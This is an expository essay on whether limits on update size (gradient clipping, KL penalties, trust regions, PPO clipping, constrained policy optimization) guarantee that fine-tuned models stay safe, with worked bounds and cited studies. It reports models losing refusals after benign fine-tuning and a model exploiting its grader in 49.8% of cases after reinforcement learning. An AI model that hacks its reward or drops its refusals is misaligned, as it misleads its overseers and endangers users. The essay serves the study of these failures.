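# Do Limits on Update Size Keep Machine-Learning Models Safe?

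## What step-size limits are, and what would make them a safety guarantee

Machine-learning models learn through many small changes to the numbers that determine their behaviour. Many training methods restrict those changes. Some cap the size of a single update, and others add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from an earlier version. A step-size limit, in the broad sense, is any rule that bounds or penalizes how far training moves a model, whether that movement is measured in the model's internal numbers, its outputs or the effects of those outputs. Engineers introduced many of these limits to keep training from breaking down, but they can also look like a safety measure, because a model that has moved only a little ought to behave much as it did before.

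Suppose a company offers a chat model that refuses harmful requests. A customer sends in ordinary data, and the company trains the model further on it while limiting the size of every update. Can the company assume the model will still refuse harmful requests?

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) recreated such a company's situation in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained eight chat models on five harmless datasets, in 138 runs, and tested each resulting model on 288 harmful requests. Before the extra training, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of the requests. After 200 updates on 1,600 examples of everyday or coding instructions with answers, it complied with 34% to 59%, depending on the dataset and the random seed. The same amount of training on school mathematics or medical questions left compliance at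 1.4% or below. Across all the models, compliance rose by ten percentage points or more in 84 of the 138 runs, although nothing in the training data suggested that harmful acts were acceptable. These runs show how much compliance can rise unintentionally, but none had an explicit limit on how far the model could move, so they leave the company's question open.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) raised this worry with a hypothetical customer who fine-tunes a well-behaved model into an educational chatbot for high school students. The customer trusts the model's original refusals too much and takes no precautions of their own, so they may not notice if the training weakens those refusals.

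### The parts of an update

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a language model, that determine its output for any input. Training scores the current outputs with an error measure and computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the error fastest. The update moves the weights the opposite way, and the learning rate sets how far:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

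Google defines fine-tuning as a second, task-specific training pass on an existing model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common form that takes less compute, trains only small added matrices instead of all the weights (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Cao and colleagues used LoRA in 120 of their runs and trained every weight in the other 18. Those 18 runs used a learning rate ten times smaller, yet Llama's compliance with harmful requests was even higher than in the LoRA runs, between 53.5% and 84.4%. The learning rate alone is evidently a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changes.

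It often helps to ignore the weights and treat the model as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each action or output in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces outputs, a scoring rule or a second model gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward is only a proxy for what the designers want. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as improving such a proxy through shortcuts instead of solving the intended task. In an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model never exploited its grader before reinforcement learning, but did so 49.8% of the time after training without any limit.

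### Measuring the distance between two policies

Suppose a model can respond to a particular harmful request only by refusing or complying. The reference model, the earlier version used as the baseline, refuses with probability 0.99 and complies with probability 0.01. After training, these probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10.

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two models give to any one event. In this example it is 0.09.

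KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the two models assign. For policies P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs x. The average uses the outputs of P, so the order matters. With the new model in first place, the example gives 0.90 ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.01), or about 0.144. With the reference model in first place, it gives 0.99 ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.10), or about 0.071. Two identical models score zero either way.

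The direction with the new model first is called reverse KL. Lambert describes it as imposing a large penalty wherever the new model puts substantial probability on outputs that the reference model rarely produces. If the reference model in the example had complied with probability exactly zero, the reverse KL would be infinite. The forward KL, with the reference model first, would be only 0.105, because it mainly penalizes the loss of behavior the reference model had. The reverse direction therefore seems the natural one for safety, because a newly discovered exploit, as *The Persona Hierarchy Model* points out, is the sort of output the earlier model hardly ever produced.

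Both measures compare two models in a single situation. A limit on a whole model must also specify which situations count and whether it applies to the average difference across them or the largest.

### What the limits measure, and from where

Limits differ in what they measure and in which model they measure from. A per-step limit measures from the model just before the update, so its reference point moves during training. An anchored limit measures from one fixed reference model throughout. Language-model training often combines the two, which Lambert calls double regularization.

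Some limits apply to the weights. The simplest are a low learning rate and gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length. Both are per-step limits. Continual-learning regularizers, designed to let a model learn new tasks without losing old ones, are anchored limits. They penalize movement away from the old weights, most heavily for the weights that the old tasks depended on. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) applies this idea to refusals. It splits each LoRA update into a component that strongly affects refusals, which it restrains tightly, and a remainder, which it restrains less so that the model can learn the task. Deng and colleagues restrict the direction of gradients instead of their length, by confining them to a subspace taken from clean training.

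A second family applies to the outputs.

- A trust region is the set of policies close enough to the current one for the training objective's estimate to be reliable. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, maximize the estimated reward at each update while holding the average KL divergence from the old policy below a fixed number, which makes this a per-step limit.
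- Clipping, in the form that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, takes the ratio between an action's new and old probability and stops rewarding further change once the ratio leaves a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. This too is per-step, since each round ends by replacing the old policy with the new one. According to *BandPO* (2026), it has become the dominant mechanism in the later training stages of language models.
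- A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. The divergence usually runs to a fixed reference model, so the limit is anchored, and Lambert calls this the most popular way to restrain reinforcement learning from human feedback as of 2026.
- Constraints in model editing, where an engineer changes one stored fact by altering a few weights, ask for locality: answers to unrelated questions should stay as they were just before the edit.

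An output limit can be stricter for some outputs than for others. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) keeps the fine-tuned model close to a safety-aligned reference model only on a small set of safety-related tokens (the word fragments from which language models build text) and leaves other tokens largely unconstrained.

Limits on outcomes, meaning the combined results of a model's outputs, such as the share of harmful requests it answers, are less common. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) comes close to limiting an outcome. It uses a set of safety prompts paired with the desired safe replies. A prompt counts as a regression if the model's loss on the safe reply (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives that reply) exceeds its value before fine-tuning by more than a threshold. The method tries to keep the share of regressions below a chosen level, 5% in the main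 experiments. This share is only a proxy for the outcome, because it is based on the probability of certain text.

### What a limit might deliver

People who call a limit "safe" can mean very different things by the word, and the evidence for one meaning does little for another.

In the weakest sense, "safe" means that training is stable and does not collapse. There is good evidence that step-size limits help with this. In the 2017 clipping paper, Schulman and colleagues trained policies on seven simulated robotics tasks and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With clipping at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. With neither clipping nor a penalty, it was −0.39, because on one task the trained policy scored far below the random one. They observed that taking repeated steps on the same data often leads to destructively large updates.

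A limit might also ensure that expected reward does not fall. Schulman and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2015 for an idealized trust-region method. This property is stronger than stability, but it concerns only the reward, so it can hold even while a model learns to hack that reward.

The company needs a bound on the probability of specified harmful behaviour. The bound must specify the behaviour, the class of inputs and a maximum probability. For example, it might state that the trained model complies with any request in a given category with probability at most 1%. The behaviour could also be an exploit of the grader, or emergent misalignment, which is the broad harmful conduct that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Only a bound like this counts as a safety guarantee. It may allow exceptions if it states how many. Entesari and Fazlyab show with a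 short proof that an average is not an adequate substitute. For example, a mean rise in loss of 0.05 over a set of safety prompts could mean no change on nineteen prompts out of twenty and a rise of 1.0 on the other.

Technical texts do not usually claim that step-size limits guarantee safety. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) says that clipping "is not a hard trust region or a safety guarantee". That statement covers only one method, and does not rule out that some other suitably chosen limit could guarantee safety.

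### The argument for a guarantee in five premises

There is a respectable argument that it could. Because total variation distance is the largest difference over all events, it covers the harmful event as well. For any given request, therefore,

probability of harm after training ≤ probability of harm before training + total variation distance.

In the two-outcome example, both sides equal 0.10, since 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The inequality follows from the definition, so it holds however the model works inside. If training takes many updates, the last term becomes the sum of the distances covered by each update. A limit on KL divergence also limits the total variation distance, because the square of that distance never exceeds the KL divergence, as Schulman and colleagues note.

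So if the terms on the right are known and small, the company has its guarantee. To conclude this from the fact that it limited the updates, the company needs the following premises.

1. (Enforcement) The limit holds in the training actually run. A constraint on paper and a run that satisfies it are separate things. The method of Entesari and Fazlyab, for instance, keeps the model inside the permitted region if the constraint and its gradient are exact, whereas a real run estimates both from small batches of examples. They suggest a safety margin to absorb the error.

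2. (Coverage) The limited quantity tracks behaviour on the inputs that matter. A company that measures drift on its customer's data may be measuring it on recipes and spreadsheet questions. The refusals concern requests that appear nowhere in that data, and the inequality above applies to one request at a time.

3. (Rare events) A small average change excludes a large rise in rare harm. Most output limits constrain an average over many situations and outputs, and harmful outputs from a well-behaved model make up a very small part of any such average.

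4. (Starting point) The reference model is safe. The probability of harm before training is the first term on the right, and no limit on movement reduces it. Among the eight models that Cao and colleagues tested, compliance with harmful requests before any fine-tuning ranged from 0.7% to 24.3%. Staying close to the model at the top of that range means staying close to one that helps with roughly a quarter of them.

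5. (Accumulation) Many limited steps stay limited in total. If each of 200 updates may shift the probability of some event by 0.001, the worst case is a shift of 0.2. Whether real training comes anywhere near the worst case depends on whether the updates pull in the same direction.

A per-step limit needs all five premises to guarantee safety. An anchored limit measures total movement directly, so where it actually holds, steps can't add up to more movement than it allows, but the choice of reference model matters more. Limits on measured safety results come closer to coverage than the others do, to the extent that the prompts in the safety set resemble those users will send.

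## Trust regions and the guarantee that reward will not fall

The main theorem behind trust regions gives conditions under which an update cannot lower the return, the total reward that a policy collects over time. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is just below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, the return cannot exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 100. The theorem is a natural place to look for the company's guarantee because it draws a conclusion about the new policy's return from a limit on its distance from the old policy.

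### Mixing in a small share of a new policy

The idea goes back to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). They wanted a measure of performance that improves at every update. Greedy dynamic programming, a standard method, estimates how good each action is in each state, then switches entirely to the actions with the highest estimates. This works if the estimates are exact. If the largest error in any state is ε, the return can fall by 2γε/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, that is 198ε.

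Their alternative, conservative policy iteration, changes the policy only a little:

new policy = (1 − α) × old policy + α × candidate policy

The guarantee depends on the candidate's average advantage, so the candidate need not be better in every state. The advantage of an action in a given state is the extra return expected from taking that action once and then following the old policy again. Kakade and Langford average the advantages of the candidate's actions over the states that the old policy visits to get the policy advantage, A. Let R be the largest possible reward, and scale the return so that it lies between 0 and R. Then giving the candidate a share of α = (1−γ)A/4R guarantees a gain of at least A²/8R.

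The guaranteed steps are tiny. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and a policy advantage of 0.1, the candidate gets a share of 0.025%, and the return rises by at least 0.00125. The algorithm stops when it can't find a candidate with a large enough advantage. With a tolerance of 0.1, this takes at most 7,200 rounds. Kakade and Langford also allow for sampling error by collecting enough data in each round to keep the chance of a wrong decision below a chosen level.

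### Why the estimate goes wrong as the policy moves

The return of a new policy exactly equals the old policy's return plus the discounted sum of the advantages of the new policy's actions along the path that the new policy takes. There is no data on that path before the update, so training uses a surrogate that adds up the same advantages over the states that the old policy visits.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a corridor, which earns 0.5, or a staircase. On the stairs it earns 1 if it walks and 0 if it runs, because running makes it fall. The old policy takes the stairs 1% of the time and always walks, so its return is 0.505 (ignoring discounting). A candidate policy always takes the stairs and runs.

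The surrogate adds 0.495 to the candidate's predicted return for choosing the stairs, because a robot that walks on the stairs gets a reward of 1. Running has an advantage of −1, but the old policy is on the stairs only 1% of the time, so the surrogate subtracts only 0.01 for it. The predicted return is 0.99, but the true return is 0. The table shows what happens when the robot adopts the candidate only in part.

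| Share of the candidate | Surrogate | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 10% | 0.554 | 0.544 |
| 50% | 0.748 | 0.500 |
| 100% | 0.990 | 0.000 |

A 10% share does improve the policy, by close to the amount the surrogate predicts. The gap between the two columns is 0.99α². It grows with the square of the share because an unexpected fall requires two departures from the old behaviour. The robot must take the stairs instead of the corridor, and then run instead of walking. The surrogate misses these falls because it estimates the effect of each departure as if it were the only one.

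### The bound

Mixtures of policies are awkward to use with neural networks. In their 2015 paper on trust regions, Schulman and colleagues extended the result to any two policies that choose actions at random. In this version, α is the total variation distance between the policies in the state where they differ most. One can pair the two policies' random choices so that they pick the same action in any given state with probability at least 1 − α. The chance that they disagree before step t is then at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ.

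As long as they have not disagreed, both policies are in the same state and the surrogate makes no error. Once they have, the error at any one step is at most 4αε, where ε is the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state. Adding up over all steps, with discounting, gives

error of the surrogate ≤ 4εγα² / ((1−γ)(1−γ(1−α))) ≤ 4εγα² / (1−γ)².

Since α² never exceeds the KL divergence, it follows that

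true return ≥ surrogate − C × maximum KL, with C = 4εγ/(1−γ)².

The maximum is over all states. If the policy does not change, the KL is zero and the right-hand side equals the old return. The highest value of the right-hand side is therefore no lower than the old return. Because the right-hand side is a lower bound on the true return, the policy that maximizes it has a true return at least as high as the old one. Repeating the procedure gives a sequence of policies whose return never falls.

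But the constant C is very large. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600, so a maximum KL of 0.01 allows a fall in return of 396 in a task where the return cannot exceed 100, and the bound rules nothing out. Limiting the fall to 1 would require a maximum KL of about 0.000025. Setting ε to 1 also makes the bound look tighter than it may be, because an advantage in such a task could in principle come close to 100.

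Part of the looseness comes from the last step of the algebra. With α = 0.1, the middle expression above gives a permitted loss of 36 instead of 396. This bound is informative, but it still allows a single update to lose more than a third of the highest possible return.

The problem gets worse as γ approaches 1. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a radius of (1−γ)/(8γ) for the trust region that the theory supports. This is about 0.0013 at γ = 0.99 and zero at γ = 1, where the theory permits no update.

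### What the practical algorithm gives up

Schulman and colleagues knew that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small. The algorithm they ran, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), departs from the theorem in several ways. It replaces the penalty on the maximum KL with a limit on the average KL, because limiting the maximum would require a separate constraint for each state. They set this limit to 0.01 in all their experiments. TRPO also estimates the advantages and the KL from samples, whereas the theorem assumes exact advantages.

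The algorithm also approximates the constraint with a quadratic formula to find a direction and a step length. It then shortens the step until, by sampled estimates, the surrogate has improved and the KL divergence is within its limit. "Trust Region Policy Optimization" reports that without this last check, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that wrecked performance.

TRPO solved all the simulated control tasks it was tested on, including hopping and walking. A closely related method that used a fixed penalty instead of a constraint never learned to hop or walk forward. On cart-pole, a simple balancing task, limiting the maximum KL, as the theorem requires, led to somewhat slower learning than limiting the average KL, but the two otherwise behaved much alike. This is encouraging, but cart-pole was the only task small enough for the comparison, and its policy had six parameters.

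The experiments used γ = 0.99 and a KL of 0.01, the same values as in the worked example above. The theorem does not rule out a collapse at those settings, so it can't explain TRPO's good record.

Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, recovered part of the proof for the algorithm people use. He derived a bound based on the average divergence, and from it a worst case for a single TRPO update:

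new return − old return ≥ −√(2δ) γε′ / (1−γ)²

Here δ is the limit on the average KL. ε′ is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the old policy's advantage averaged over the new policy's actions in that state. It is zero if the policy has not changed. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the guarantee allows reward to fall by up to 1,400 times ε′.

How much that is depends on ε′, which the limit on average KL does not control. A state that the old policy reaches once in a million steps hardly affects the average, but the new policy may behave disastrously there, and that one state then determines ε′. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that no function of the average KL can bound the maximum. If the two policies differ only in one state, which occurs with probability p, and the KL there is 1, then the average goes to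 zero as p does, while the maximum stays at 1.

In Achiam's version of the bound for estimated advantages, the penalty on the divergence grows with the largest error in the estimates, so poor estimates justify only smaller steps. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) goes further, stating that the guarantees for mainstream algorithms apply only in tabular or near-tabular settings, where the learner can store a separate entry for each state. This is fair for training runs, in which nobody can compute the exact advantages or the worst state, but slightly too strong for the inequality itself, which holds for any two policies, including neural networks.

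### Language models

In training, a language model usually writes a whole answer and then receives one reward, with no discounting, so γ = 1 and the constant C is infinite. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derived a replacement penalty for answers of at most T tokens. It is 2ξT(T−1) times the square of the largest total variation distance on any token, where ξ is the largest possible absolute reward. For a 1,000-token answer, a reward of at most 1 and a distance of 0.001 on the worst token, the penalty is about 2, which is again more than the reward could fall.

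In a second version of the bound, the penalty is 4ξ times the total variation distance, summed over the tokens of an answer and averaged over the old model's answers. If the distance averages 0.0001 per token, the penalty for a 1,000-token answer is 0.4ξ. The bound can therefore be informative for language models if the updates are very small.

Li and colleagues did the same calculation for a 4,096-token reasoning task. With a KL of at most 0.0001 on every token, the classical bound allows the surrogate to be wrong by up to 1,677, when the highest reward is 1. They derived a family of tighter bounds, the best of which reduce this to 8.2, or to 4.1 if the total variation distances are also known, but both figures still exceed 1. One of their bounds, which needs only the maximum KL per token, drops below 1 once that maximum is under about 0.000003.

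Their training method discards a whole answer from the update if any of its tokens exceeds the KL threshold. This is stricter than checking an average, but it covers only the answers the model produced, while the bound applies to every text the model might have to continue.

*EPIC* (2026) removes the source of the error in another way. It reweights each token by how much more or less likely the new model is than the old one to have written the preceding text. The objective then equals the true improvement and needs no correction for changed states. The condition for improvement still assumes exact advantages and bounded rewards, and it applies to one fixed prompt at a time.

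### Explicit safety costs

All of these bounds apply only to the reward as written, so they do not rule out reward hacking. They also do not ensure that the company's chat model keeps its refusals. If the reward measures how well the model answers customers' questions, the model could stop refusing entirely without lowering the return.

One response is to write the safety requirement down separately. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) notes how hard it is to design a single reward that reliably marks the states to avoid, and so separates the two aims: maximize the reward, and keep an expected cost below a limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, brought this to trust regions. At each update, their method (CPO) looks for the policy with the highest surrogate reward that satisfies two conditions:

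current cost + estimated change in cost ≤ d

average KL from the old policy ≤ δ

The cost is a discounted total, like the return, and d is the limit that the designer sets. They prove two propositions about an exact solution of this problem. The first is the worst case for the return given above for TRPO, which CPO inherits. The second concerns safety:

new cost ≤ d + √(2δ) γε_C / (1−γ)²

ε_C is the counterpart of ε′ for costs. It is defined by averaging the old policy's cost advantages (how much extra cost an action brings) over the new policy's actions in each state, then taking the largest absolute value over all states. If the new policy does something very costly in just one state, ε_C is large, even if the robot never visited that state during training.

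This proposition bounds a stated safety quantity for neural networks after every update. Of the results in this section, it comes nearest to what the company wants. The allowance is measured from d, not from the previous policy's cost, so unlike the allowance in TRPO's reward bound, it does not accumulate from one update to the next. The method measures the cost afresh each time and corrects for what it finds.

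The guarantee is weak because the allowance can be large. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, which makes the factor multiplying ε_C about 5,600. In one of their tasks, the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step in a forbidden zone, so the discounted total can't exceed 200, and the limit was 10. The proposition rules out some of the possible totals in that task only if ε_C is below about 0.034.

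The experimental results were far better than that. In the Circle task, a simulated robot earned reward for running around a wide circle but had to stay within a strip narrower than the circle. The cost limit was 5 for a point-shaped robot and 10 for both a four-legged robot and a humanoid. In the Gather task, the robot earned a reward of 10 for each apple and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb it touched. The cost limit was 0.1 for the point robot and 0.2 for the four-legged one. The team ran the point robot with five random seeds and the others with ten.

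CPO brought the cost almost directly to its limit in all five combinations of robot and task. TRPO, which does not account for costs, exceeded the limits. A rival method that gradually adjusts its penalty usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. In the Circle task with the four-legged robot, this method kept the cost roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost spiked. Results with a fixed penalty depended heavily on its weight. In the same task, robots incurred massive costs with a weight of 1 and never earned any reward with a weight of 5.

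Some of this success came from engineering that the proposition does not cover. The practical method solves only an approximate version of the problem, so an update can break the limit. When no permitted update would satisfy the constraint, the method takes a recovery step that reduces the cost and ignores the reward. In four of the five combinations, the team also tightened the constraint by adding to the cost a predicted probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. The cost curves they compare across methods include this addition. They found that the true cost was still close to the limit without it.

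Even a perfect version would limit only the cost as written. The Circle cost depends only on the robot's sideways position, so a humanoid that flails its arms inside the strip incurs no cost. The limit is also an average over episodes. A Gather limit of 0.1 permits one bomb in ten episodes, or all eight bombs in one episode out of eighty (again ignoring the slight discounting). For the chat model, the company would have to write a cost that detects harmful compliance and include harmful requests in the training so that the method could measure that cost.

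### Many small steps

TRPO and CPO both limit each step, so the accumulation premise must be tested separately. In the worst case, the total variation distance after several updates is the sum of the distances for each update. Pinsker's inequality, a slightly sharper version of the relation used above, bounds the square of the total variation distance by half the KL. A KL of 0.01 in some state therefore allows a total variation distance of about 0.07. After 15 updates the sum is 1.06, which rules nothing out because no probability can change by more than 1. Schulman and colleagues ran 200 updates on their walking tasks and 500 on Atari games.

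KL divergence doesn't even add up in this way. Suppose the probability of an action falls from 1% to 0.1% in one update and to one in a hundred million in the next. With the older policy as the first argument, the KL divergences of the two steps are 0.014 and 0.011, but the divergence from the first policy to the last is 0.128, about five times their sum.

This makes it hard to extend a safety proof from one update to many. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) guarantees that a policy still satisfies its constraints after one small update. It also considers two updates for policies that draw their actions from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, as robot controllers often do. If each update has a KL of at most ε, and ε is small, the KL between the policies before and after both updates is below 8ε. The paper offers safety over n updates only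 as a hypothesis. *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2026) gives the exact worst case for two steps. Language models choose from a list of tokens, so neither two-step result applies to them directly.

How far many steps really lead depends on their directions. For small changes, the KL divergence is approximately

KL ≈ ½ dᵀFd,

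where d is the change in the weights and F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to small weight changes in each direction. In this approximation KL behaves like a squared length. Take 100 updates with a KL of 0.01 each, and treat F as constant. If all the updates are at right angles to one another (as F measures angles), their squared lengths add up and the total KL is 100 × 0.01 = 1. If they all point the same way, the length grows a hundredfold and its square ten-thousandfold, so the total is 100. Updates that cancel out could bring the total back to zero.

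The approximation becomes inaccurate well before a KL of 100, so these figures give only the range. Even so, the same per-step limit can lead to very different outcomes. Real training probably falls between the two cases, since noise scatters the updates while a steady reward keeps pushing them in the same direction. If the reward favours some exploit in every batch, the updates that strengthen it will tend to align.

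The TRPO experiments show how much a policy can change through limited updates. The simulated robots started with randomly initialized policies and learned to swim, hop and walk within 200 updates, each limited to an average KL divergence of about 0.01. The policies were supposed to change completely, and the limit was there to keep their performance from collapsing during training.

An anchored limit would have prevented this. If training keeps the KL from one fixed reference model below 0.01 in a given state, no action's probability in that state can differ from the reference by more than about 0.07, whether training takes 15 updates or 15,000. But a robot that started out moving at random would still be moving almost at random when training ended. An anchored limit is more useful to a company that starts from a model it already trusts and can do without large changes.

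## Clipping and whether the limit is enforced

TRPO checks the KL divergence before it accepts a step. Most training runs have no such check and rely on either gradient clipping or the ratio clipping in proximal policy optimization (PPO; Schulman et al., 2017), both of which take much less computation. Neither operation measures how far the model has moved, so the premise that the limit is enforced needs testing for both.

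### Gradient clipping

Let g be the gradient, ‖g‖ its length and c a chosen threshold. The rule is

if ‖g‖ > c, replace g with c × g/‖g‖.

Clipping the gradient's norm to at most c leaves its direction unchanged. Under plain gradient descent, no update can move the weights further than the learning rate times c. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and c = 1, 200 updates move the weights by at most 0.004 in total. This limit holds at every step of a real run, but it applies only to the weights, and a small change in the weights may change the outputs a lot or hardly at all.

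Few language models train with plain gradient descent. Most use Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight:

change in weight = − learning rate × m/√v

Here m is a running average of that weight's recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. Real implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, and AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly. If clipping halves every gradient, it halves both m and √v, so the weight changes by the same amount. So if every gradient in a run is longer than 1.0, clipping at 0.5 and clipping at 1.0 give practically the same run.

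Under Adam, a weight with a steady gradient moves by about one learning rate per update, however small the gradient is. In a model with 8 billion weights, an update that moves each weight by 0.00002 has a total length of about 1.8, roughly 90,000 times the limit that clipping sets for plain gradient descent. Clipping therefore no longer usefully limits the length of the step, though it still reduces the influence of an occasional batch with an unusually large gradient.

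### Large gradients and lost refusals

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, studied which training examples most weaken a model's refusals. They took Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 harmless instructions with answers, and computed the length of the gradient that each example produces in the original chat model. They then fine-tuned the model on 3,000 examples, which were either those with the longest gradients, those with gradients closest to the median length, or a random selection. To measure the attack success rate, they counted the share of 520 harmful requests that the model answered instead of refusing.

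For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate was 2.1% before fine-tuning. It rose to 5.8% with medium gradients, 12.7% with random examples and 18.4% with the largest gradients. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate rose from 3.2% to 4.9%, 9.8% and 15.1% under the same three conditions.

The examples with large gradients had short answers rather than unusual content. In the 10,000 Dolly examples that Bach and colleagues examined, answers averaged 11.5 tokens in this group, 54.6 in the medium group and 201.7 in the group with the smallest gradients. Many of the large-gradient examples were classification tasks. A chat model tends to give long replies, so a short target answer produces a large error and so a large gradient. Because gradient size and answer length vary together, the cause is hard to identify.

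Their explanation is that large gradients partly undo the safety training, moving the model back towards its earlier state. The model's outputs did move in that direction. The evidence from the gradients is weaker. In parts of the final layer, larger gradients pointed somewhat more towards the old weights (correlations of 0.18 to 0.41), but the middle layers showed no such effect.

A second experiment compared several protections as the models learned four tasks in sequence: Dolly, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the four stages and three random seeds. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) is a continual-learning regularizer, and O-LoRA trains each new task in weight directions at right angles to those of earlier tasks.

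| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random sample of the data | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| Gradient clipping at 0.5 | 31.2 | – | – |
| KL penalty | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Examples with medium gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 already included clipping at a threshold of 1.0. Halving the threshold to 0.5 reduced the attack success rate from 36.7% to 31.2%, but lowering it to 0.1 brought no further improvement (32.4%). Training on a random sample did as well as the best clipping. All these averages have standard deviations of about 13 or 14 points, so the differences among them mean little.

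Bach and colleagues conclude that the problem is caused more by which examples the model learns from than by the size of the gradient. Clipping normally applies to the average gradient of a batch (32 examples in these runs), so it shrinks every example's contribution by the same factor. Examples with large gradients still dominate the direction of the average.

However, they trained with AdamW. Under plain gradient descent, lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.1 would have cut the longest possible step tenfold, but under AdamW it may have changed the steps very little. The comparison is good evidence that gradient clipping as normally used does not protect refusals, but it does not show what a true tenfold cut in step size would do.

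Selecting examples worked better but took about 50% more training time. It is not a guarantee either, since Qwen2.5 still answered five times as many harmful requests as before fine-tuning, and the results depended heavily on the order of the tasks. Llama answered 18.3% of harmful requests with the four tasks in one order, but 1.0% and 0.8% in two other orders. Selecting the examples with the smallest gradients instead gave lower rates on all three models (8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0%), but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

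### The clipped objective in PPO

PPO collects a batch of actions from the current policy and then takes several gradient steps on that batch. For each action, let r be its new probability divided by its old one, and A its estimated advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where clip replaces a ratio outside the band with the nearest end of the band. With ε = 0.2 there are four cases.

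| Advantage | Ratio | Effect of this sample on the update |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Up to 1.2 | Raises the action's probability |
| Positive | Above 1.2 | None |
| Negative | 0.8 or more | Lowers the action's probability |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | None |

Once the probability of a good action has risen by more than 20%, or that of a bad action has fallen by more than 20%, the action no longer contributes to the gradient. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the action still contributes, however large the change, so that training can correct the mistake.

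Nothing in the table pulls a probability back once it has moved too far in the rewarded direction. Every ratio equals 1 at the start of a round, so clipping has no effect on the first gradient step, even if that step moves some ratios far outside the band. Removing a sample's gradient also doesn't hold its probability in place, because all samples share the same weights and a step that improves the other samples can push that probability further out. Adam adds to the problem because its running average still includes gradients from before clipping took effect.

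Wang, He and colleagues (2019) confirmed this on simulated robots in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*. They proved that if the gradient of the whole objective points even partly in a clipped sample's rewarded direction, a small enough step moves that sample's ratio further outside the band. Across a million samples, this condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. On three of the six robot tasks, over 30% of the ratios ended a round outside the band. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost all tasks, though the intended limit was 1.2.

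They also showed that even a perfectly enforced limit on the ratio would not limit the KL divergence, because PPO computes the ratio only for the action the policy took. Suppose that action keeps its probability of 0.5 while a second action falls from 0.2 to zero and a third rises by 0.2. The ratio is 1, but the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is infinite.

Clipping still had a large effect in these experiments. When Wang and colleagues widened the band to 0.4–1.6 or removed clipping, the ratios grew much larger and training failed on every task. Their remedy was a penalty that pushes the policy back once it leaves the trust region. This improved the final reward by about 15% on one walking task and 25% on another. One variant provably keeps every ratio inside the band, but only if the force pushing it back is infinitely strong and the optimization is exact.

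### Tokens and whole answers

In a language model, each action is a token, and the ratio is a poor measure of how much a token's probability has changed. Suppose training raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.003. The ratio is 3, so PPO clips it, although the probability has risen by only 0.002. Qi and colleagues give an example of the opposite error in their 2026 work on trust regions. A token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.808, just inside the band, so PPO does not clip it, even though the total variation distance is at least 0.19. If that token opens a refusal, the model now begins its reply in some other way 20% of the time instead of 1%.

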